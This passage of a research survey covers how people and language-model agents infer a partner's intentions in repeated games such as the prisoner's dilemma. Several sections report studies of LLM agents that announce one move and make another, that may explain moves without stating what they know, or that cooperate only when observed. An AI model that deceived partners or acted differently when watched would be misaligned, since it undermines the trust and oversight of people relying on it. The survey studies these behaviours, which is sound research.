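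People in the experiments reasoned this way. They read short stories and rated what they believed before and after learning what two characters did. When the characters had a formal relationship, participants took sharing food as stronger evidence that they wanted the food. When participants had to infer the relationship, they took biting from the same food as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the characters were hungry or the alternative was inconvenient. A simpler model that treated risky sharing as a direct sign of intimacy did not predict that these circumstances would matter.

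The full model's predictions correlated with average human judgements at about 0.99, both in stories about food and in stories about acts such as sharing a bed or confiding a secret. Chen and colleagues used a language model to list what the characters could have done instead and to rate each option for effort and risk. Earlier tests of inverse planning mostly used mazes and grids, where the researchers specified all the options. But participants were judging fictional characters whose acts didn't affect them, and someone who has just lost money may reason differently.

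### People who expect hostility

*Reciprocity with stochastic loss* points out that in most research on reciprocity, players can observe both intentions and results. When intentions are hidden, people differ in what they assume. *Hostile attribution bias* is a tendency to read ambiguous harm as deliberate. Psychologists usually measure it by giving participants a story or video, such as one in which a classmate spills a drink on someone, and asking whether the classmate meant to do it.

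In an experiment published in 1980, the psychologist Kenneth Dodge staged an incident in which schoolboys learned that an unseen boy had spoiled a puzzle they were working on. Boys with a reputation for aggression retaliated more than other boys when it was unclear why he had done it, but the two groups reacted similarly when the act was plainly hostile or plainly well meant.

Two later meta-analyses, with larger samples, also found that children who attribute more hostility to others tend to be more aggressive. One, by Bram Orobio de Castro and colleagues in 2002, combined 41 studies with about 6,000 participants, and the other, in 2019, combined 111 studies. In both, the strength of the link varied considerably between studies. A correlation also can't show whether attributing hostility makes children more aggressive or the reverse. A child who often fights may meet more real hostility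 and reasonably come to expect it.

The dice and wage games can't measure this bias, because the responder sees what the other player chose. The bias could affect play in the repeated games with hidden intentions, but Rand and colleagues estimated players' strategies, not how much hostility each player expected. These experiments therefore don't show how strongly the bias affects behaviour in economic games.

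In a Bayesian model, the bias could take two forms with very different consequences. One is a more hostile prior, which good behaviour soon corrects. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, for example, someone who starts with 9:1 odds that the partner is a defector will have odds of about 5:1 that the partner is a cooperator after seeing two cooperative moves.

A person may also be wrong about how often cooperators and defectors cooperate. Suppose someone believes that a cooperator defects by accident only 1% of the time, while a defector pretends to cooperate 70% of the time. Each cooperative move then multiplies the odds that the partner is a cooperator by only 1.4, while each defection divides them by 30. If a well-meaning partner defects by accident once in every eight moves, the seven cooperative moves multiply the odds by about 11, which is too little to make up for the one defection. This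 person therefore becomes more certain that the partner is hostile as the game goes on.

### Why do accidental results matter?

One explanation is that people make a mistake when they judge an act by its accidental results. Cushman and colleagues call this an *outcome bias* and note that the law shows a similar pattern. In Massachusetts, someone who shoots to kill and misses can expect about five to ten years in prison, while someone who means only to frighten a person but accidentally kills them faces a mandatory life sentence.

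But responders in the dice game don't seem to have been confused about intentions. When asked to guess which die the roller would choose, 28 of 30 explained their guess by citing the die's most likely result. The 14 who took intentions into account still responded strongly to results. And evening out the money isn't a mistake if a person cares about equality.

Cushman and colleagues suggest that people may instead punish accidents to teach others to avoid them. A lesson is useful only if the other person has some control over the outcome, which fits the extra punishment for selfish results when the roller had chosen the die. If the fair die mirrors the selfish one, choosing the selfish die raises the roller's expected share by $2.50. If the experimenters always carried out responders' reactions, a roller who chose the selfish die would lose about $3.60 more on average than one who chose the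 fair die. That would be enough to make the fair die more profitable, while the $1.47 punishment for intention alone would be too small to do so.

However, a responder who can see the die could teach the same lesson by punishing only the choice, without punishing rollers who chose fairly. The players also didn't expect to meet again, so Cushman and colleagues have to assume that people carry over a habit from repeated dealings. Rand and colleagues' results don't obviously support this, because players who did meet repeatedly mostly ignored accidents. But the error rate in those games was fixed, so their partners couldn't have prevented the accidents. A better test would be a repeated game in which players could pay to make errors less likely.

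If punishment is for teaching, people should judge a partner differently when choosing one than when punishing one. *To Punish or to Leave* (2015) makes this prediction for a version of the dice game in which some responders can punish the roller and others can switch to a new one. Punishment should depend on both the roller's intention and the result, while switching should depend only on the intention, which better predicts what the roller will do next.

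A third explanation is that results are often the best evidence available. A selfish split is four times as likely to come from the selfish die as from the fair one (again assuming that the fair die mirrors it). A responder who couldn't see which die the roller chose, and who initially thought both choices equally likely, should therefore be 80% sure that it was the selfish one. Anyone with a plausible excuse could exploit someone who ignored results. An agent that judges its partner by reward alone similarly relies on results because it can't see what the partner does.

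This explanation fits the repeated games well, because most people stopped relying on results once they could see intentions. It doesn't directly explain the dice game, where the choice of die was already visible. Cushman and colleagues suggest that people may focus on results out of a habit that protects them against deception, even when nobody can deceive them. That is plausible, but the habit would have to be much weaker in Rand and colleagues' experiment, where most players overlooked an accident once they saw the intended move.

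## Can language models infer a co-player's intentions?

A language model such as GPT-4 can play a repeated game without any learned Q-values. In each round, a program writes the rules, the payoffs and all earlier moves into a prompt, and the model replies with its next move. The network doesn't change during the game, so the model has to infer its partner's intentions from the history afresh each round. Researchers call this *in-context* inference. In some experiments the model answers with a single letter, while in others it first writes a prediction, a description of its partner or a few sentences of reasoning, which then influences its move.

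Playing well with a partner can involve three abilities: predicting the partner's next move, identifying the strategy or intention behind its moves, and choosing a good reply. An agent can have one without the others. If Blue has taken the last three red coins it could reach, Red can predict that Blue will take the next one without knowing whether Blue is retaliating or taking the coins unprovoked. Red could also identify the reason and still respond badly. Studies of language models often measure only one of these abilities, or only the final score, which depends on all three.

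### Predicting a partner without acting on the prediction

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 144 two-player games in which each player chose between two options. The models were GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, all released by 2023. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the options had neutral names such as F and J.

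GPT-4's clearest failure was in a coordination game called the Battle of the Sexes. The players earn points only if they choose the same option, and then the one who prefers that option gets 10 and the other gets 7. GPT-4's partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so it earned 50 points over ten rounds when it could have earned 85 by alternating too.

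When asked to predict this partner's next move, GPT-4 answered correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was only observing the game. When it was asked to make a prediction first and use that to choose its own move, GPT-4 started alternating from round 5.

The researchers also tested this method with 195 people, who each played both the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4. When GPT-4 predicted the person's move before choosing its own, the pairs coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes and the people earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pairs cooperated slightly more often, but the people's scores did not clearly change.

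GPT-4's play in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret. In each round, players earned 8 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which Akata and colleagues call unforgiving. This partner would have cooperated in those nine rounds whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting earned GPT-4 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how the partner would behave, it defected in every round. Its defection therefore doesn't show that it failed to recognise a cooperative partner.

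GPT-4 became more forgiving, as people do, when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. In the preprint of the study, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) report that GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. But the prompt included this explanation, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could have worked out for itself that the other player's defection might be a mistake.

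### Scoring hypotheses by their predictions

A language model can easily write a plausible but wrong description of its partner. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that uses GPT-4 to describe its partner and then tests the descriptions:

1. GPT-4 reads a record of past encounters and writes a hypothesis about the partner's strategy. It also sees its best earlier hypotheses, so it can improve on them.
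2. It uses each leading hypothesis to predict what the partner will do next.
3. Each hypothesis gets a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent then updates the hypothesis's value: $V\leftarrow V+0.3\,(r-V)$.
4. Once a hypothesis has a value of 0.7, the agent uses it to plan. Until then, it uses the newest hypothesis.

A hypothesis whose value starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to reach the threshold. One wrong prediction lowers even a perfect value of 1 to 0.4, so the agent quickly notices when a partner changes strategy. But if one in eight of the partner's moves were accidental, each accident would push even the correct hypothesis below the threshold.

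The score also works badly for unpredictable partners. If a partner tosses a coin to choose between two options, the hypothesis "it chooses at random" is true, but its predictions are right only half the time, so its value stays around 0. Bayes' rule avoids this problem because it compares probabilities instead of counting correct guesses.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, players walk around a grid and collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection. When players meet, their payoffs depend on what they have collected. The agent has to navigate the grid, but it doesn't have to work out which behaviour counts as defection, because the resources are already labelled.

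The agent earned more in this game than three other agents based on language models, and had the best score of any method with five of the ten kinds of partner. With tit-for-tat partners, it sometimes left a defection unpunished, while the other language-model agents and their partners kept retaliating against each other. It also punished partners that started by defecting, and once this persuaded them to cooperate, it cooperated too.

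However, a reinforcement learning method called OPRE earned the most overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently, because GPT-4 often crossed the whole grid for resources it could have picked up nearby. They also note that fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat can do well in this game without identifying the partner. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well each agent understood its partner.

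A rock-paper-scissors game on the same kind of grid provides better evidence. The agent earned about zero or less while gathering information, and much more once a hypothesis passed the threshold. A version that didn't score or refine its hypotheses did worse, because GPT-4 named the right strategy only some of the time. But this game is purely competitive, so the agent never had to decide whether its partner was cooperating.

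### Partners as short programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method in which a language model writes many short Python programs that could explain an agent's behaviour. A program specifies what the partner will do in a particular position, which a verbal description such as "my partner is reciprocal" doesn't. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they predict the observed actions. Each program assigns a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ to the action it predicts and $\varepsilon/(|A|-1)$ to each of the others, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions.

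In Coins, one program might send Blue to the nearest coin of any colour. Another might send Blue only to blue coins, unless Red has just taken a blue coin, and then Blue takes the next red one. Programs can store information about the past, so the second program could represent retaliation without any beliefs about beliefs.

Each program predicts a single action, so the method can make a milder version of Grim's mistake. Suppose Blue steps right when moving down would have been just as good. With five possible actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a program that predicted "right" gives this step a probability of 0.9, while one that predicted "down" gives it 0.025. This multiplies the odds in favor of the first program by 36, even though both might be cooperative. An agent could avoid this error by adding up the weights of all the programs that leave red coins alone, but it would have to work out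 which ones do.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE with a fairly small model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, in a grid world where agents follow scripts such as patrolling or collecting green blocks. ROTE's predictions were about as accurate as people's, for programmed agents and for people acting out the scripts. People were better at predicting behavior in some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

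Programs that ROTE inferred in one layout also made good predictions in another. A conditional cooperator could run such a program to predict whether its partner would steal in a situation that hasn't come up yet. But Jha and colleagues tested only whether ROTE could predict actions, not whether it could recognise a cooperator.

In an *open-source game*, players submit programs instead of choosing moves and can read each other's code, so they don't have to infer it from behaviour. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading language models could predict and classify such programs, and had the models write their own. Some of the models' programs were cooperative and others deceptive, so a player that can read its partner's code still has to judge whether the partner is cooperating.

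### What models represent, report and do

A model's internal activity may contain information about its partner that isn't reflected in its answers or moves. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for such information in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model, to estimate facts about the game from the language model's internal activity just before it chose a move. They then compared the probe's estimates with the language model's answers to direct questions and with its moves.

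In one set of experiments, Llama played a repeated game with random payoffs against a partner that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The probe usually estimated these probabilities more accurately than Llama did when asked. Llama would have earned more in about 95% of games if it had chosen the best reply to the probe's estimate. Its actual play got only 34% of the way from the result of random choice to the best possible result.

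These results don't prove that the models had worked out their partner's strategy, because a similar probe that saw only the list of past moves did nearly as well. Estimating this kind of strategy is mostly counting. But the models failed to use information they could report, since they would have earned more by choosing the best reply to their own stated estimates. Part of the problem was a bias towards the action labelled A. When A was the best reply, the models often chose it with a probability above 90%, but they were much less consistent when the best reply was B.

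The models were worse at identifying a partner's type when this took more steps of reasoning. The prompt described two types, and the model had to work out which one it was playing:

| How the types differed | Accuracy of the larger models |
|---|---|
| Each had its own fixed probabilities of choosing A and B | Above 75% |
| Each had different probabilities in "blue" and "red" rounds | Below 65% |
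| Each had different payoffs | No better than with blue and red rounds, and sometimes near chance |

The last task is closest to inferring intentions, because the model has to work out how a player with each set of payoffs would behave and compare this with the partner's actual moves.

The models also became worse at updating their estimates as the game went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in an estimate with the change that Bayes' rule would require, which is the log-likelihood ratio that Wald's test adds up. Llama's internal estimates changed by about the right amount early in the game, but by too little later. The partner's first and most recent moves were also the easiest to read from Llama's activity. A partner might exploit this by cooperating at the beginning and end of a game and defecting in the middle.

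The gap between stated estimates and moves may be smaller in newer models. In GPT-5.4 mini, it largely disappeared with two actions but came back with three. None of these experiments tested conditional cooperation, because the partners' probabilities were fixed and the model's choices couldn't influence them.

Two other systems choose moves with a calculation separate from the language model. In one method from *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the language model only identifies the partner's strategy, giving more weight to recent rounds. Ordinary code then simulates the game against that strategy and chooses a move.

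Each agent in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* uses a *sequence model*, which learns to predict what comes next in a record of play, much as a language model predicts text. Its initial training data came from 200,000 prisoner's dilemma games between randomly generated players. During play, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to higher rewards. These simulations include the partner's predicted reactions, so the agent can take retaliation into account without ever naming the partner's strategy.

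### What models write about their partners

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) asked models to explain each move before making it, and collected 31,949 explanations. The models played in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs, mostly alongside ten classic strategies. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and successful strategies gained copies in the next phase.

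In one explanation, a Gemini model correctly identified that its partner was alternating between cooperating and defecting. The model defected, which is the best reply to a partner that doesn't respond to the other player's moves. In another, an OpenAI model described a partner that was choosing at random as somewhat willing to cooperate.

The tournaments also included a Bayesian program that considered only four partner types: tit-for-tat, Grim, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. With the newer models and a 10% chance of ending, this program grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini grew from two to three and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. The models' more flexible reasoning about their partners gave them no advantage over Bayes' rule with a short list. However, the list suited this tournament, because two of the other strategies were on it and several more were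 variants of tit-for-tat.

Recognising a partner mattered much less when each round had a 75% chance of being the last, since matches then lasted only 1.33 rounds on average. Gemini defected 98% of the time and ended with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini, which cooperated 96% of the time, died out, as did the Bayesian program.

In the last tournament, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku played each other, the Bayesian program and a random player. They differed most in how they responded to defection:

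| Player | Cooperates after mutual cooperation | Cooperates after the partner exploited it | Cooperates after it exploited the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 9% | 16% |
| Bayesian program | 100% | 4% | 48% |

These figures don't show whether Claude was more likely to see a defection as a mistake or more willing to forgive a deliberate one. They also describe models from 2024 and 2025 and may not apply to newer ones. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between model generations as well as between companies.

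### Does the written reasoning drive the move?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the written explanations are part of how the models decide, because each model writes its explanation before its move. They had two other language models read a 10% sample of the explanations and judge whether each one included reasoning about the partner's strategy. About three quarters of them did. When a partner had just defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76% of the time if their explanation included such reasoning, and never if it didn't.

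This evidence is weaker than it seems because one of the two judges counted any explanation that referred to the partner's past moves, such as "they defected, so I will defect". Almost any explanation for retaliating will mention the defection, so retaliation will rarely come with an explanation that ignores the partner, whatever caused the move. The other judge required an explicit hypothesis about the partner's strategy, which is closer to inferring an intention.

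Payne and Alloui-Cros also point to mistakes. In one match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had always cooperated, although its partner had just defected. The model then cooperated, as we would expect if its explanation determined its move. But the OpenAI models cooperated in more than 80% of moves in the tournaments with a 25% chance of ending, which included this match, so the model may have been likely to cooperate anyway and written an explanation to fit.

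A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the move changes. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the probe's estimate of the partner into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably, though their payoffs didn't consistently improve. Changing the corresponding internal activity had a weaker effect. Written text can therefore influence a move, but the models' stated estimates were often less accurate than the probe's, which suggests that a model's explanation can leave out information the model has.

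### Does familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma inflate the results?

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, including which strategies do well. Payne and Alloui-Cros acknowledge this, but argue that memorisation can't explain their results, because the matches ended at random, the models faced new partners, and models presumably trained on the same literature played differently from one another.

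These arguments show that the models weren't simply repeating games they had read about, but the models could still have applied familiar lessons to new matches. Some of Gemini's explanations mention tit-for-tat by name, and one describes its record of success. A model that recognises tit-for-tat among classic strategies might not be able to infer the intentions of an unfamiliar partner in an unfamiliar game.

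Renaming the moves removes one clue that a model could use to recognise a familiar game. Akata and colleagues used neutral letters and tried different cover stories, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving, so it is less likely that it was responding to the word "defect". It could still have recognised the game from its payoffs, which Sobotka and colleagues prevented by using random ones. Neither study compared how well a model judges the same partner in a familiar game and in a disguised one. That comparison would measure the effect of familiarity directly.

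A model's choices can also depend on how the prompt presents the game. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), GPT-4 cooperated in a one-off prisoner's dilemma presented as a situation between friends. It reasoned that it should show trust now because it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. This may be a sensible inference, since people expect more cooperation from friends. A difference that depends only on the language of the prompt is harder to justify. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin, although the game was the same.

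### Partners that deceive

Partners who try to mislead are a harder test. The games that Sobotka and colleagues used included The Chameleon, in which every player except one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the player who doesn't know the word tries to blend in. The probe identified this player more accurately than the models did when asked. But by the third turn, the models' internal updates matched Bayes' rule less than half as well as they had at first, so their judgements became less reliable as more clues came in.

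*When Agents Lie* (2026) studies deception about the players' own plans. In each round, a language-model agent privately plans its move, announces a move to the others, and makes its actual choice after hearing everyone's announcements. It also rates its trust in each other player. In the next round, its prompt includes these ratings with a short reason, such as that a player announced one move and made another.

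Researchers can use the private plans to distinguish a planned lie from a change of mind. An agent that planned to defect but announced cooperation was lying from the start, while one that planned to cooperate may have changed its mind after hearing the others. The other players see the same broken promise in both cases, so they can learn that the agent is unreliable but can't tell from a single broken promise whether it intended to deceive them.

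## What must each method know, and what can none of them tell?

The table below shows what information an agent needs to use each method for judging its partner. T marks what it needs in training, and P marks what it needs during play.

| Method | Partner's actions | Partner's rewards | Partner's policy or a stand-in | Simulator of the game | List of types | Shared idea of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
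| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | P | T, P | T, P: learned in self-play | T, P | No | Highest total, always split the same way |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | No | T | T: learned in self-play | T | No | Highest total, always split the same way |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | T, P | No | P: the agent's own policy | No | No | What the agent would do in its partner's place |
| Niceness matching | T, P | No | No | No | No | None, but the game must look the same from both sides |
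| Cooperation-degree detector | No, only images of the board | T | T: a cooperative and a defecting policy | T | Two extremes and the mixtures between them | The weights the designer put on each player's reward |
| Cooperative and competitive planners | P | P | P: calculated by planning | P: the rules of the game | Two intentions | A weighted total, with weights the agent can infer |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | P | P | P: calculated for each type | No | P | The same utility function |

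### Assumptions that are easy to miss

Reciprocal Q-augmentation uses the agent's own cooperative policy as a stand-in for its partner's. Morri and colleagues require both players to have the same actions and the same "game logic", which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both rank the four outcomes in the same order. A buyer and a seller wouldn't meet this condition. The formula for training the policy also averages the agent's Q-values over the partner's policy, $\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$. A researcher who trains both players on one computer can look this policy up, but an agent learning against a stranger would have to predict it.

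Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) also models the partner as a copy of the agent, since it learns the partner's cooperative policy through self-play. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the designer has to choose the right "focal point", the version of cooperation that both players will expect. The designer can replace the sum of rewards with another goal without changing the rest of the algorithm, but the algorithm can't determine which goal is right.

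Consequentialist conditional cooperation needs only the agent's own rewards during play, but its thresholds are accurate only if rewards are as high as they were in the simulations. If fish are scarce this year, the agent's total reward falls and the agent stops cooperating with a partner who has done nothing wrong. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that when an unknown condition affects both players equally, the agent could compare the two players' rewards, but it would then have to see its partner's rewards during play.

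### Clumsy cooperators and competent saboteurs

More data makes an estimate more precise, but it can't help an agent choose between two explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour. Suppose Blue always takes a red coin when it is next to one, and always leaves a blue coin alone. If only the next step matters, Blue could be trying to raise the joint total but mistaking each colour for the other, or it could be seeing the colours correctly and trying to lower the total.

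| Blue is next to | Effect of taking it on the joint total | Clumsy cooperator | Competent saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red coin | −1 | Takes it, expecting to add 1 | Takes it to lower the total |
| A blue coin | +1 | Leaves it, expecting to lose 1 | Leaves it so that the total doesn't rise |

Each act is equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule, seeing the acts never changes the odds between them. But the right response differs, because Red could help the clumsy cooperator by pointing out its mistake, whereas it can only protect itself from the saboteur.

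Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide behaviour into a reward function $R$, which is what someone wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into a policy $\pi=p(R)$. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Any reward function can explain any policy with a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the rewards are.

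An observer might hope to rule out such explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. For any planner $p$, they define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Someone who competently pursues a goal therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always acts against that aim. The second explanation is barely longer, because it adds only two minus signs. Some of the shortest explanations are useless, such as the one in which Blue wants nothing and simply follows its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer because it has to describe many specific biases.

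Watching Blue in more games won't always help, because the opposite planner paired with the opposite rewards fits its behaviour in every game. More specific kinds of clumsiness are easier to test for. For example, if Red numbered the coins, a partner that had only confused the colours would stop stealing.

Most Bayesian methods tacitly assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Observed choices alone cannot confirm this. If the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and all the rewards leaves the probability unchanged, since $(-\beta)(-Q)=\beta Q$. The methods rule out the reversed explanation by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the players' rewards and their consistency together in competitive games, but it also assumes that the consistency parameter is positive.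 It fixes the overall size of the rewards too, because larger rewards and greater consistency have the same effect on behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*, and argue that people must share many of them because people often agree about who is being irrational. It seems safe to assume that people usually choose better options, but more detailed assumptions can be wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that inferred rewards can be very sensitive to errors in the model of behaviour. It also describes a way to measure competence separately, by watching people in tasks where their goal is known. For example, researchers have estimated drivers' skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit an obstacle.

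Red could use the same approach by watching Blue collect blue coins alone. If Blue makes a wrong move only 2% of the time when it has every reason to do well, clumsiness is a poor explanation for why it takes a third of the red coins. This wouldn't work if Blue also pretended to be clumsy when alone.

### Inferring rewards in games

Methods that infer rewards from behaviour are known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Even for a single person whose planner is known, behaviour doesn't determine the rewards completely. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, an observer can't distinguish the true reward $r$ from

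$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state. The added terms cancel over time, as the values did in the sum of debits, so every Q-value in state $s$ changes by the same amount. A debit compares two actions in the same state, so this ambiguity doesn't affect it.

The ambiguity can be more harmful in a game. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that it remains even if the observer knows how much the players care about each other. In a game, the expected next state also depends on the other player's policy, so if Red infers Blue's rewards while cooperating and then starts to punish Blue, the added terms no longer cancel. Red could therefore calculate the debit correctly but misjudge how much a punishment would hurt Blue.

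An observer also has to assume something about how the players respond to each other, commonly that they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate how little this reveals about the payoffs. If an observer sees two players hunt a stag together, it can conclude only that neither would earn more by hunting hare while the other hunts stag. The other payoffs could be almost anything. In one game that fits, a player who switches to hare loses 2 points, while in another the player who switches loses nothing and its partner loses 3. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) gives the extreme case where all payoffs are zero, so any behaviour is an equilibrium.

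A wrong assumption can lead an observer to miss a social dilemma. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. An observer who treats each round as a separate game in equilibrium will conclude that neither player could gain by defecting.

Freihaut and Ramponi can infer more by assuming a noisy equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. In their example, both players have the same payoffs:

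| Player's choice | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | $A$ | $C$ |
| Hare | $B$ | $D$ |

One player hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, and the observer knows how consistent each one is. Each percentage gives one equation, and together they imply that $A-B$ is about 3 and $D-C$ is about 1.

These figures compare a player's own options. They don't determine $A-C$, the amount a player loses when its partner hunts hare instead of stag, because this loss doesn't affect which option is better for the player. Red could infer from one-shot choices like these how much Blue gains by stealing, but not how much Blue would lose if Red stole in return, which Red needs to know to choose a punishment.

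Stronger results exist for purely competitive games, but players have nothing to gain by cooperating in those. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which only one set of rewards fits the players' behaviour. When more than one set fits, its method estimates all of them.

### Learning by varying one's own behaviour

Watching how a partner responds to a single policy can fail to reveal the partner's rewards, however long the agent watches. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove this for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. The follower's choice depends only on the average reward that each of its actions earns against the leader's policy, and different reward functions can give the same averages.

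For example, suppose the leader chooses X or Y with equal probability, and a follower can either take 1 point for certain or gamble. The gamble gives one follower 4 points if the leader chooses X and nothing if the leader chooses Y, while it gives another follower 2 points either way. Both average 2 points from the gamble, so they behave identically. If the leader then always chooses Y, the first follower will usually take the certain point and the second will usually keep gambling.

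Bergerault and colleagues therefore have the leader choose policies that reveal the most about the follower's rewards. After $K$ responses, the leader's expected loss from what it still doesn't know falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. In general, no method could achieve a substantially better rate. In simulated patrols against poachers, this approach matched or outperformed the alternatives, including methods that learned from the behavior of players already in equilibrium.

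Conditional cooperators can also learn more by experimenting, as the DriftER algorithm does. But Bergerault and colleagues' proof covers only one-shot games, and they describe games that unfold over time as an open problem. They also assume that the follower responds to the leader's current policy without trying to mislead the leader. A partner that realised Red was experimenting might hide its normal responses.

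### Selfish partners that imitate cooperators

A partner may also behave well only because cheating doesn't yet pay. The probability of the observed actions under a policy $\pi$ is

$$P(\text{actions}\mid\pi)=\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

which depends only on the states that have come up so far. If two policies agree in all those states, no amount of past behaviour can distinguish them, even if one would betray the agent in a state that hasn't come up yet. A partner that stays just under a detection threshold leaves some evidence of defection, but a perfect imitator leaves none.

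Suppose Red and Blue play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, and Red will never cooperate again if Blue defects. After defecting, a selfish Blue would earn 1 point per round instead of 3, a loss worth

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}=18$$

points at the time of the defection. Defecting in an ordinary round gains only 2 points, so Blue cooperates. If a round then comes along in which defecting would gain 25 points, Blue defects. Until that round, its moves would be identical to those of a sincere cooperator.

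Punishment therefore encourages cooperation but makes that cooperation weaker evidence of a partner's goals. The selfish learner that learned to cooperate with amTFT, for instance, was still maximizing only its own reward. This isn't a problem for the agent as long as the punishment remains large enough to deter its partner from defecting.

A clean record is less informative when more selfish players have a reason to keep one. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), each player has two interactions. Honest players cooperate with anyone who has a clean record. Strategic players always defect in their second interaction, but some cooperate in the first to protect their record. If half of all players are honest and 60% of the strategic ones reach their second interaction with a clean record, the chance that someone with a clean record is honest is

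$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.6}=62.5\%.$$

If every strategic player kept a clean record, the chance would be 50%, the same as if there were no records.

Even if Red knew what Blue wanted and how competent Blue was, it might be unable to predict Blue's future behaviour because it could still be uncertain about Blue's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work in ordinary patients. An observer wants to predict which treatment the AI would choose for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Given its past behaviour, the AI could believe that the first treatment is better for these patients by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, or that the second is better by up to 0.8.

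Red can use Blue's past behaviour to rule out some of the choices Blue might make in other cases, especially if the new conditions were already common. Red can therefore make better predictions about situations like those in which it has seen Blue act.

### Tests that make cooperation costly

Red could try to expose an imitator by increasing the gain from defecting. But in the example above, a selfish Blue would turn down any gain of less than 18 points to keep Red's cooperation. A selfish partner and a sincere one would therefore both resist a 10-point temptation. Only a temptation above 18 points could distinguish them, and Red might lose a lot if Blue failed the test.

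A partner's willingness to pay for trust is also ambiguous evidence of its character. In *The Trust-Building Game* (2025), a player pays to send signals of trustworthiness only while trust is below a certain level. The player has no hidden good or bad character in this model and pays because greater trust leads to higher rewards later.

An easier test is to remove the partner's reason to protect its reputation. *SODE* (2026) describes such a test for language-model agents. In one condition, the agent is told that future partners will see its choice, and in the other, that its choice is anonymous. If it cooperates only in public, it is probably concerned about its reputation. But the test works only if the agent believes its choice is anonymous.

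### Communication and evidence from other games

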